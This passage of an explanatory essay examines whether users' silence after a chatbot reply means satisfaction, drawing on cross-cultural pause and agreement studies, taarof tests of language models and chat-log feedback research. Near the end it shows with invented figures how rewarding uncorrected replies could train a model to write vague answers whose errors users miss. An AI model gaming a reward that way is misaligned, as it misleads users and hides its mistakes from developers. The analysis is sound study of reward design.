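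Two differences should make today's chatbot users more likely to speak up than Corti and Gillespie's participants. A current chatbot can usually explain what it meant and revise its answer, so users have a better reason to ask. Users also tend to want something from the conversation, while the participants could talk about anything and lost nothing if a remark made no sense. However, the effort of typing discourages users from speaking up, whereas participants in the London experiment could say "What?" aloud.

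The experiments on politeness and on repair also measure different kinds of frankness. A person may tell a researcher who asks that a chatbot's answer was poor, but not bother to tell the chatbot. Someone who finds it easier to criticise a machine than a friend may still correct the machine less often, because they care less whether it has understood.

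## How silence and politeness differ across cultures

Many of the people in these experiments lived in Britain or the United States, but people all over the world use chatbots. Some of the findings should apply elsewhere better than others. Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners asked for clarification in the same few ways in all twelve languages they recorded. People may still differ across cultures in how ready they are to disagree. For example, two users may both ask the model what "truss" means, but only one of them would tell it that 200 °C is too hot.

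### How long a pause has to be

Anthropologists have reported large differences between cultures in how quickly people answer each other. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, checked these reports by timing answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages, ranging from those of small indigenous communities to those with many millions of speakers. The average gap between question and answer was 208 milliseconds, according to a summary of their figures in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at about 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469. In every language, people tried to avoid both long gaps and talking at the same time, and they answered faster when confirming something than when denying it.

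The slowest and fastest languages therefore differ in response time by less than half a second. Stivers and colleagues think people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference this small can feel like a fundamentally different way of talking. A Dane who answers at an ordinary Danish pace might well sound reluctant to a Japanese listener.

Ten languages are a small sample, and at least one other language seems to have longer gaps. *Expanded transition spaces* describes conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, in which the average gap between question and answer was 750 milliseconds, about one and a half times the longest average in the ten languages. The researchers warn against a direct comparison because they measured the gaps differently, and the figure comes from only 62 questions.

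Listeners also have to interpret how long a speaker waits before replying. Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence*, made versions of a phone call in which one friend replied to another's request or opinion immediately, after 600 milliseconds or after 1,200 milliseconds. American, Italian and Japanese listeners, each in their own country and language, rated how willing the replying friend was to help or how much that friend agreed. All three groups gave lower ratings when the gap was longer.

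The groups' average ratings also differed, which the researchers plausibly interpret as a sign that the three groups expected different amounts of agreement. But people in different countries also use rating scales differently, which may explain part of the difference. The finding that all three groups heard a delay as a bad sign is more reliable because it is based on comparisons within each group.

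A chat model can't hear such pauses, but the timing studies show that people can share a signal and still disagree about how much of it is normal. An outsider who knows the signal but not the local norm will regularly misread people, each time in the same direction.

### When "yes" doesn't mean agreement

Misreading of this kind has done serious harm in Australian police stations and courts. Eades (2016) explains in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* that people in many Western societies take a silence of more than about a second in an interview to mean that the speaker has nothing to say or is inventing an answer. In much Aboriginal conversation, whether in English or in a traditional language, silence is a normal and useful part of talking.

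Agreement can mislead even more than silence. Linguists call it "gratuitous concurrence" when people say "yes" to a question whether or not they agree with it, and sometimes without understanding it. Observers have described Aboriginal people doing this in interviews since the mid-1800s. In *The case for Condren*, Eades (1993) analysed a police interview with an Aboriginal man and concluded that his alleged confession to murder rested on a misreading of how he answered questions.

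A speaker may say "yes" out of politeness, cooperation or submission, or to agree only for the time being. A listener who expects a plain "yes" to be definite takes it as a commitment. If the speaker later contradicts it, the listener thinks the speaker has changed their story. Otherwise, neither of them finds out that they understood the answer differently.

The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Select AFSL* (2022) includes part of a phone call in which this probably happened. The case concerned an insurance seller's treatment of fourteen customers, ten of them Indigenous. Near the end of the call, the sales agent asked an Aboriginal customer, quickly and indistinctly, whether he was happy and had understood everything. The customer said "Sorry?" The agent responded by checking a postal address, and the customer said "Yep, yep".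 The agent then congratulated him on being covered and asked again whether he had understood. "No worries," said the customer. The agent asked, "Is that a clear yes?" The customer answered "All clear" and then, a moment later, "I got all the key, yeah."

Eades, who gave expert evidence, concluded that the customer had probably misheard the question about a clear yes and repeated part of it to keep the conversation moving. The judge accepted her evidence. Yet the customer had asked for clarification in one of the most common ways, by saying "Sorry?", and the agent had answered with a different question. After that the customer only agreed, so a developer who counted objections in this transcript would find none.

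Judges had already begun to address the problem in 1976, when the Northern Territory's Supreme Court used *R v Anunga* to set out guidelines for police who question Aboriginal suspects. Police haven't always followed them. Eades (2018) describes a Western Australian case, *WA v Gibson*, that showed how serious the consequences can be. The University of New England's profile *Dr Diana Eades* credits the case with prompting an official investigation and changes to police interviews.

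Dean Mildren, a judge in the same territory, stopped lawyers from asking leading questions, which suggest their own answer, when a witness seemed too likely to agree. He also introduced jury directions about Aboriginal ways of using English. The standard version, which he and Eades prepared in 1995, is full of qualifiers such as "many", "often" and "may", and reminds jurors that they decide which evidence to accept.

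Other judges have objected to how their colleagues applied this guidance. In *Stack v WA* (2004), a man convicted of manslaughter appealed because the trial judge had stopped his lawyer from putting leading questions to an 18-year-old Aboriginal witness. The appeal succeeded by two judges to one. All three judges accepted that gratuitous concurrence exists, but the majority saw no sign of it in this witness, who lived in a suburb of Perth, had done well at school and spoke no Aboriginal language. The transcript also showed him disagreeing "vigorously" with some of the lawyer's suggestions.

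Eades replies that living in a suburb and not speaking a traditional language are poor guides to how someone uses English. She would rather know whether the witness had spent much of his social life among other Aboriginal people. Her point about his background is convincing, but his vigorous disagreement is harder to dismiss because it is evidence about this particular witness. It still doesn't guarantee that he would have contradicted the lawyer on every point.

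Culture is also only part of the explanation. In the insurance case, Eades thought that the legal language and the agents' closing questions made empty agreement more likely. According to ASIC (2022), the regulator that brought the case, the court found that the companies had coerced four customers, with tactics that included speaking too quickly and ignoring repeated objections. Almost anyone might say "yes" under such treatment. LINGUIST List's review *Forensic Linguistics* describes how an earlier book by Eades placed the cross-examination of three Aboriginal boys in a long history of conflict and injustice. People with that history have reasons to placate an official that have little to do with conversational style.

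A chatbot user has more time than the insurance customer, can reread the text and isn't facing a police officer. But if a model ends its recipe with "Does that all make sense?", the question is much like the sales agent's, and "yes" is the easiest answer. A question that can't be answered with "yes", such as "What kind of oven do you have?", would get more reliable information from any user.

### Why satisfaction scores differ between countries

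Survey researchers have measured the habit of saying "yes" in far larger groups. They call the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content acquiescence. A related tendency, courtesy bias, is to give a kinder answer than one believes to avoid offending the person asking. Both can raise satisfaction scores without any improvement in what people are rating. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) points out that a researcher who compares average scores between countries may be comparing how people fill in questionnaires.

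Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, calculated an acquiescence score from existing surveys in 16 countries, most of them European. They subtracted the share of statements a person disagreed with from the share the person agreed with, separately for positively and negatively worded statements, and averaged the two results. Someone who agrees with everything scores 1, and someone who agrees with one kind of statement as much as they disagree with the other scores 0. Across the countries they could compare, acquiescence was higher where people were poorer, less individualistic and less happy with their lives.

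A developer probably couldn't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from each country's satisfaction score. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found that the kind of culture with the most acquiescence, or yes-saying, depended on the type of question. When people marked how far they agreed with a statement, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. When people read a description of someone and marked how similar that person was to themselves, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance and consistency.

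Smith and colleagues cite an earlier finding that countries' acquiescence scores from different surveys correlate at between 0.5 and 0.7, so the differences between countries are at least partly stable. The explanation for them is unsettled. Two earlier studies they review disagree on whether acquiescence is associated with cultures that strongly dislike uncertainty or with those that mind it less.

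Evidence on courtesy bias comes mostly from health care and is also mixed. In a survey at a Nepalese hospital, 99% of patients said they were satisfied with their privacy. *Patients' attitudes towards privacy in a Nepalese public hospital* questions this figure because it fitted badly with the patients' other answers and because the only interviewer was a doctor. *Clients' satisfaction with preventive services for malaria during pregnancy in Anambra state* cites research by Dunsch and colleagues in which satisfaction was about 40% lower when people were interviewed at home rather than as they left the clinic.

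Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, tested the same idea in poor districts of Nairobi and Lusaka and found almost no evidence for it. They interviewed some new mothers about their care while still in the health facility and others by phone a week or two after they went home. They asked about things such as respect and communication, and converted the answers to a score out of 100.

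| City | Score when asked in a facility | Score when asked by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Lusaka | 56.8 | 57.5 |

The samples were large enough to detect a difference of about four points, so a drop like the one Dunsch and colleagues found would have been obvious. But Jiwani and colleagues assumed that women spoke freely on the phone. They had recruited all of the women in the facilities, so some may have been just as careful on the phone. The questions also asked how often particular things had happened, which may have left less room for courtesy than a general question about satisfaction.

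The Lusaka women gave their care a score of about 57 out of 100, but about 84% of them said they were generally satisfied with it. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, which deals with Syrian users of mental health services, notes that people with few alternatives may be afraid to criticise the service they depend on, and that people who have experienced poor care often expect little. Someone who expects little can be sincerely satisfied with a poor service, so the Lusaka women may have meant what they said. A chatbot user who has never had a good answer in their own language might be satisfied with a mediocre one for the same reason.

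None of these studies counted how often chatbot users object in different countries, and a simple count would be hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of users are dissatisfied in each of two countries, but 40% of the dissatisfied users object in the first country and only 20% in the second. The developer will see objections from 12% of users in the first country and 6% in the second, and may conclude that the model works twice as well in the second. The developer could also mistake a difference in model quality for a difference in culture, because a model that makes more mistakes in one language can attract more corrections there even if its users are reticent. To separate users' reticence from the model's error rate, researchers would have to plant the same errors in each language.

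### Taarof

Polite words can also mislead a listener who didn't grow up with them and takes them literally. In Iran, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. Iranians call this ritual politeness taarof. It involves refusing things one wants, making offers one doesn't expect the other person to accept, and playing down compliments.

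Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether language models could take part in taarof. They wrote 450 short scenes, which native speakers reviewed, and gave each model a role such as guest, employee or passenger. Iranian custom called for taarof in 70% of the scenes. In the rest it would have been out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and the boss should simply accept some. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour, and it agreed with human judgements in 94% of a sample of 50. Three groups of eleven people also responded to 30 of the scenes.

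| Who replied | Appropriate replies where taarof was expected | Appropriate replies where it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Current models may do much better, but the mistakes of these older ones are still informative. Like the non-Iranians, they did badly when people didn't mean what they said, though they did well otherwise. Their replies could also be polite without being appropriate. A program that detects politeness classified about 84% of the replies by Llama 3, one of the five models, as polite, but only about 42% of its replies were appropriate where taarof was expected.

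Misunderstandings also happened in the other direction. In one scene, a guest declines chocolate and the host insists, "I won't take no for an answer." One non-Iranian participant playing the guest replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

The models did much better when Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote the scenes in Persian. On scenes where taarof was expected, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, went from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points. The researchers also trained Llama 3 on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies, which raised its score on a separate set of such scenes from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score.

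The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat a polite refusal as something other than a refusal, but not that Iranians use taarof with chatbots. The models played people in scenes with other people, and only about a quarter of the scenes tested whether they recognised a ritual phrase when someone else used it. A user who writes "You've helped enough, I won't trouble you any more" could be performing taarof or could need no more help.

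### Nationality or the person's own record

Having a model interpret a user's silence according to the user's language or country risks stereotyping, though a developer might want to do so because Persian prompts helped so much. In one scene from the taarof experiment, set in an Iranian company, a woman offers a colleague some of her lunch. GPT-4o, as the colleague, refused, saying that sharing food wasn't appropriate "especially given our genders". Custom did call for an initial refusal, but for reasons unrelated to gender, so the model had reached an acceptable reply through a stereotype. Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users choose whether a system adapts to their culture instead of having it make assumptions about who they are.

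A person's country is also a weak predictor of how readily they agree. In the surveys that Van Dijk and colleagues analysed, the average acquiescence score ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, depending on the topic. Within a typical country, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.32. If the scores followed a bell curve, between a quarter and two fifths of people in that country would have scored below zero, meaning they leaned towards disagreeing. Part of this spread is noise, because each person answered a limited number of questions. Still, on one topic, differences between countries accounted for only 6% of the variation in how people used the scale.

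We can use the earlier example to compare knowing a user's country with knowing their personal record. In that example, half of the dissatisfied users were outspoken and half were reticent, and one silence raised the chance of satisfaction from 70% to 79%. If 70% of dissatisfied users in another country were reticent, which would be a large national difference, one silence would raise the chance only to 75%.

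If the user has already corrected an earlier reply they were unhappy with, they are probably outspoken, whichever country they are from, because outspoken users are seven times as likely as reticent ones to do this. If they then say nothing after the next reply, the chance that they are satisfied is 86% in the first country and 83% in the second. With these invented figures, one earlier correction changes the estimate by about seven points, and the user's country changes it by three or four.

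Wrong guesses about reticence are also unpleasant for the person being judged. A model that assumes a user is too polite to object may keep asking whether they are really happy, or discount a "yes" that they meant. A jury that discounts an Aboriginal witness's real agreement likewise disregards what the witness meant. Using country averages is less objectionable when a developer compares whole sets of logs, because no individual is then treated according to a guess about them.

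Learning from a user's own corrections has limits too. A model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each one with no record of past corrections, and someone who readily corrects a cooking time may still defer to the model about medicine. Reticent users, whose silence is the hardest to interpret, also make the fewest corrections to learn from. A user who has sent fifty messages without a correction may be very reserved or may have received fifty good replies.

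## What chat logs show about users who do not object

Anyone with access to chat logs can count how often users object. Outside researchers mostly use two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a website where people test and compare language models. WildChat holds conversations from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to share them. Before counting objections, researchers have to decide which messages react to the model's last reply and which just continue the conversation.

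### Sorting users' next messages

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' reactions into five categories. One of the three researchers read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message, left out those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 reactions in the remaining 223. The examples below come from the chicken conversation, not from the paper's data.

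| Category | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thank you" | 9 |
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I'm asking how to roast a whole chicken" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, it's a fan oven, so 180" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Is that with the oven already hot?" | 24 |

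These reactions came from 77 conversations, about a third of the total. Users told the model it was wrong in only 31 of the reactions, so at most 14% of all conversations contained such a statement. A second annotator relabelled 68 conversations, and the two annotators agreed fairly well on what counted as feedback (Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

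The true number of corrections may be higher. To save time, annotators could read just the user's messages and look at the rest of the conversation only if something seemed like feedback. Annotators who did this could easily miss an embedded correction, such as a question that mentions "the fan oven at 180" in passing.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted a scheme that Petrak and colleagues published in 2023, but dropped its "Ignore and Continue" category, which was for users who carry on after an error. They dropped it because it only makes sense if somebody has also marked the errors in the model's replies, and nobody had done that for LMSYS.

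Annotators had marked the errors in conversations with a chatbot from 2019. A sample of 100 conversations contained 48 errors and only 11 user reactions to them. Even if every reaction concerned a different error, users said nothing about at least 37 of the 48, or 77%. This is the best estimate these logs give of the share of wrong replies that users leave uncorrected. It doesn't show how many of those users were dissatisfied, since some won't have noticed the error. People may also expect more from today's models.

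### Counting reactions message by message

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They used the same five categories and counted all but praise as negative feedback. Two of the researchers separately labelled about half the conversations and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback. The table shows how many messages contained feedback. It leaves out one LMSYS conversation that had a faulty label.

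| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Praise was rare, and negative feedback was common in later messages. Only 14 of the 179 WildChat messages contained no feedback. Taken at face value, the table suggests that users hardly ever continue without reacting.

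But these rates don't apply to users in general. The LMSYS conversations included only those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, not the 146 in which they found none. Adding those 146 back lowers the share of second messages with feedback from 58% to about 20%, if they really contained none.

Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations at random, but there are only 34 of them, and nearly half of the messages come from the later parts of the longer conversations.

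The definition of negative feedback also matters. For example, Liu and colleagues take the request "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" to mean that the first plot didn't fully satisfy the user. The user may instead like the plot and want to add to it. As *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out, a follow-up may advance a task instead of revising it. The guidelines that Liu and colleagues followed list "Can you provide a code solution for this?" as a request for clarification, so a user who asks for a shopping list to go with a recipe might well count as dissatisfied.

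Feedback rises over the course of a conversation, perhaps because people who have what they need tend to stop, and those who stay are more likely to have something left to fix. Only 32 of the 74 LMSYS conversations reached a third user message. The rise doesn't have to mean that users become unhappier or more outspoken.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in all 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, and found them in about 13%. In the sample that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, at least 88% of conversations contained feedback. The figures differ partly because Liu and colleagues defined feedback more broadly and partly because GPT-4o missed some signs.

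Praise isn't always a good sign either. Liu and colleagues found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the conversations they read, users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request, and some encouraged it to go further. A developer who used praised replies as examples of user satisfaction would include some of these responses to inappropriate requests.

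### What automatic detection misses

Researchers can't read a million conversations, so they use a language model to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations, and it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

Human labelers found feedback in about 67 of every 100 messages. The model detected 24 of these and missed 43, and it wrongly flagged 15 of the other 33. It detected no feedback in the remaining 61 messages, but about 70% of them did contain some, so a developer who treated those users as silent would usually be wrong.

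The 36% is approximate. Some of the totals in the paper are inconsistent, and in a separate test on the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini found more of the negative feedback, but still only 58%. In extracts of three messages, it found 69% of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and current models would probably miss less. But people don't fully agree on what counts as feedback, which limits how well any model can match their labels.

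Other detectors had similar trouble. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the open model Mixtral, which found 58 of their 101 reactions and raised 76 false alarms. Some were debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked, read the answer and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, but the researchers considered it a new question.

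Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' messages. In 50 conversations that experts had also labelled, it found 74% of the messages that showed satisfaction but only 48% of those that showed dissatisfaction. The messages in which it finds neither will therefore include a disproportionate number of complaints.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra applied automatic sentiment analysis to about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers had sent to a coding assistant. About 7% of the messages were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The rest were opening requests, which had no earlier reply to react to. The developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on only 0.6% of turns, so the analysis detected far more reactions than the buttons recorded.

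The researchers then checked about 50 messages from each group by hand and agreed with 75% of the neutral labels. If that rate held for all the neutral messages, around 6,700 of them would contain a reaction that the program had missed, more than twice the 2,900 or so that it found. The sample is too small to make that number reliable, but it suggests that many of the developers who seemed silent had in fact reacted.

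### Using reactions to improve models

One way to test whether users' reactions show which replies are good is to train a model on replies that users praised and see whether it improves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a small model on about 8,400 such replies, and a human judge preferred its answers to those of the untrained version 77% of the time. But the model did almost as well when they trained it on the same number of randomly chosen replies. Three automatic judges preferred this second version to the untrained one in 64% to 75% of comparisons, compared with 70% to 78% for the version trained on praised replies. Most of the improvement seems to have come from seeing examples of chat, whether or not users had praised them.

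Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 20,000 replies that had drawn negative feedback, using the content of each complaint to guide the rewrite. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewritten replies. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. They tested both versions of each model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

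| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench: random requests | MT-Bench: complaints | WildBench: random requests | WildBench: complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already explain clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

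They also tried a simpler method, which encourages replies that users praised and discourages those they criticised. Training with this method lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the conversations.

None of these experiments used silence as a training signal. Even complaints, which give at least some idea of what the user wanted, had mixed results.

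### When carrying on counts as satisfaction

Researchers who label conversations disagree about what it means when a user just carries on. Nam and colleagues count a user who moves smoothly to the next step as satisfied. They treat an unrelated question as impossible to judge, along with a message that states a new task or reports an error without comment. But if the model's last suggestion caused the error, they count the user as unsatisfied, so an annotator who doesn't know the cause can't tell which label applies.

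Silence is better evidence of success after a piece of code than after a recipe, provided that the user has run the code. If the code doesn't run, an error message gives the programmer an obvious reason to go back to the model, whereas a cook gets no message that the oven is 20 degrees too hot.

Shi and colleagues label each message as a continuation or a new topic, and separately look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The signs of satisfaction include thanking the model, learning something new, sharing personal details and following a suggestion. "Since it takes eighty minutes, when should the carrots go in?" might count as following a suggestion, and therefore as satisfied, although it shows only that the user has accepted the cooking time. A continuation with none of the eighteen signs counts as neither satisfied nor dissatisfied.

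Their scheme does count one kind of silence as dissatisfaction, when the user ignores a question or suggestion from the model. If the model offers to add the ingredients to a supermarket order and the user asks which wine to serve, an annotator could mark the user as dissatisfied. Nam and colleagues' rules might class the same message as a smooth next step. This difference barely affects the overall numbers, because human annotators used this label for only 0.24% of the dissatisfaction they found.

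Amazon's researchers went furthest in treating silence as success. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* lists signs that a user is unhappy with a voice assistant: abandoning the conversation, canceling a request, interrupting the reply, saying "no" or "I said", or rephrasing the request. Suppose someone asks Alexa for a song, gets the wrong one, asks again in different words and lets the music play. The researchers assume that Alexa understood the second request correctly, because the user showed no more signs of unhappiness. They then use that interpretation to teach the system what the first request meant.

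This worked reasonably well. In a comparison on 2,000 requests, the updated system interpreted 367 better than the old one and 196 worse, with most of the others tied, so the labels must have been right often enough to be useful. But a user easily notices when the wrong song is playing and can say "stop" in a second, whereas a user who gets the wrong oven temperature may not notice for an hour.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. Their model of people searching for information by chat gives the probability that someone continues after a reply as

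P(continue) = p × (1 − s)

where p is the probability that the person still has patience and s is the probability that they already have enough information. If p is 0.9 and s is 0.5, the person continues with probability 0.45. In this model, anyone who continues is by definition not yet satisfied.

The two views are compatible because "satisfied" means something different in each. Chu and colleagues use it when the user has everything they came for, while Nam and colleagues use it when the last reply met the user's needs or helped them make progress. The user who asks about vegetables hasn't finished planning dinner but may be happy with the advice on the chicken.

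The length of a conversation is also hard to interpret. Among the Google developers, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns and neutral ones about 4. In the conversations that Chu and colleagues studied, satisfied people received an average of 3.15 replies and dissatisfied people 2.62. Developers may have stayed to get a problem fixed, and people searching for information may have asked more because the answers were good.

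### Can an outsider tell who was satisfied?

Chu and colleagues also tested how well people can judge satisfaction from a transcript. Over 45 days, 51 university students and staff asked questions they wanted answered for their own purposes. Human helpers played the part of an AI system by searching the web and replying by chat. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated every reply, and the conversation as a whole, on a five-point scale. Nine outside annotators then read transcripts and rated them as they thought the user would have.

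| What they rated | Same grade as the user | Same grade after merging "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | 33% | 62% |
| Single replies | 39% | 68% |

Three annotators rated each conversation, and the table uses the median of their grades. Much of their disagreement with users was about whether a user was satisfied or highly satisfied, which may not matter to a developer. But even after merging these two grades, the annotators misjudged users' satisfaction with about one reply in three. After they reread the transcripts and saw each other's ratings, their agreement with users on single replies rose only from 68% to 70%.

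They did much better when all three gave the same merged grade, which matched the user's about 91% of the time. When only two agreed, their grade matched the user's about two thirds of the time.

When annotators badly misjudged a user's satisfaction, they usually overestimated it. Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the user's and annotators' satisfaction ratings differed by at least two grades. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the annotators thought. The most common complaint was that a reply was too short to be useful. Other complaints were that it was too long, out of date or slow to arrive. An annotator could have noticed some of these faults in the transcript but had no way of knowing how much they bothered the user. These are the most extreme cases, so they don't show how far outsiders overestimate satisfaction in general.

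The researchers also tried to predict which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from the annotators' ratings of single replies were right 65% of the time, or 70% with the model of patience and satisfaction. Predictions from the user's own ratings of those replies were much more accurate, at about 87%.

These users were writing to human helpers, so they may have hidden their dissatisfaction more than they would from a chatbot. Someone reading a conversation with a chatbot might be better able to recognize dissatisfaction.

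An automatic system can recover part of the missing information. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) had experts rate each turn in 3,129 conversations with Alexa, while the users rated the conversation as a whole. Their system's predictions correlated with the users' ratings at up to 0.70, accounting for about half of the variation. The system also used information that a chat transcript lacks, including whether users interrupted and how long they waited before speaking again. Bodigutla and colleagues also point out that a user may be dissatisfied even when most turns succeeded.

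Studies that never ask users whether they were satisfied can make satisfaction look easier to judge than it is. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model scored users' satisfaction, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers also worked from the conversation, looking for thanks and complaints. If a dissatisfied user wrote neither, the reviewers and the model could easily agree on the wrong answer.

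### What the logs leave out

Logs don't record private dissatisfaction or errors that nobody noticed. The experiments with crossed conversations suggest there may be many unnoticed errors.

The logs contain even less about people who leave. About two thirds of LMSYS conversations and a third of the Google developers' conversations have only one user message, so researchers who study users' next messages have to exclude all of these conversations. The developers who stopped using the assistant altogether provide a little indirect evidence. Their earlier messages were somewhat more negative than those of developers who came back, but the correlation was only 0.15.

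More detailed logs would help a little. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studies signals beyond the text in 1,336 question-and-answer interactions from 59 online workers. Such signals might show whether a user looked at the sentence about the oven temperature. However, the workers' behaviour varied a great deal and depended strongly on the length of the reply, so the same behaviour could mean different things.

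The most useful study would be to ask a random sample of silent users whether the last reply met their need. If 400 answered and 84 said no, the developer could estimate directly, without using a likelihood ratio, that 21% of silent users are dissatisfied, with a margin of error of about four points. Also asking some of the users who objected would show how much more often dissatisfied users object than satisfied ones.

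Researchers have already collected some of the data needed for this. Chu and colleagues published their conversations with the users' ratings of each reply, so someone could count how often people carried on without comment after a reply they had rated poorly. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also uses the original users' ratings of single replies, in this case from conversations with language models. But a developer would still need a random sample of its own users, because people who volunteer ratings may also be more likely to complain.

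The question should come from a separate survey, not from the chatbot, and it should specify which reply it is about, because a user asked about the vegetables may not think to mention the oven. An expert could check the same replies for errors, which would show which of the satisfied users had received a wrong answer. To include people who left, the developer would have to contact them afterwards, for example by email.

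The main difficulty would be getting people to answer, since those who don't correct a chatbot may not bother to answer a survey either. If the 400 answers came from 800 requests, the true share of dissatisfied users could be from about 11%, if everyone who ignored the survey was content, to about 61%, if none of them were. Paying people to reply would narrow that range more than sending the survey to thousands more people who don't answer.

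## Training models on users' reactions

A developer who mistakes silence for satisfaction when analyzing logs gets a wrong statistic, but one who trains a model on the same mistake changes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model writes replies, a program gives each reply a number called a reward, and the developer adjusts the model to write more of what earned high rewards. If the reward is 1 when the user's next message contains no correction and 0 otherwise, the model will learn to write replies that users don't correct, which include both good answers and answers with errors that users don't notice.

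The figures invented earlier for Bayes' rule show how this could go wrong. In that example, users overlooked half of all errors and objected to 40% of the errors they noticed, as well as to 5% of right replies. If 70% of a model's replies are right, it earns the reward 90.5% of the time. Correcting every error users notice would raise that to about 95.8%. Leaving those errors uncorrected but making them as hard to spot as the rest would raise it further, to 96.5%.

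Hidden errors score slightly higher only because the example assumes that users never complain about a reply when they miss its error. If they also complain about 5% of those replies because of an unrelated slip, both changes leave the same 95% of replies without a complaint. Correct answers then earn no more reward than hidden errors, which may well be easier to produce. For example, a recipe that recommends "a hot oven" gives no temperature for the user to dispute. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the model only has to produce such replies by chance and be rewarded for them.

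The training also makes silence a less reliable sign that a reply is right. Before training, silence is about 1.2 times as likely after a right reply as after a wrong one. Once every error is hard to spot, users stay silent after all the wrong replies, and this ratio falls below 1. A developer who had tested the signal only on logs from before the training wouldn't anticipate the change.

### When the user is a teacher

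Silence has nevertheless worked as a training signal in experiments where people were trying to teach a machine. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could then reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

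People meant different things by doing nothing. In 125 of the 227 training sessions with volunteers, they usually rewarded right moves and let wrong ones go without comment. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions, and they punished wrong moves and stayed silent about right ones in only 6. Silence therefore meant "wrong" far more often than "right", the reverse of the default view of conversation. Some of these volunteers came from dog-training groups, where people learn to reward and not to punish. Paid online workers training the same cartoon dog often responded to both kinds of move in 85% of sessions.

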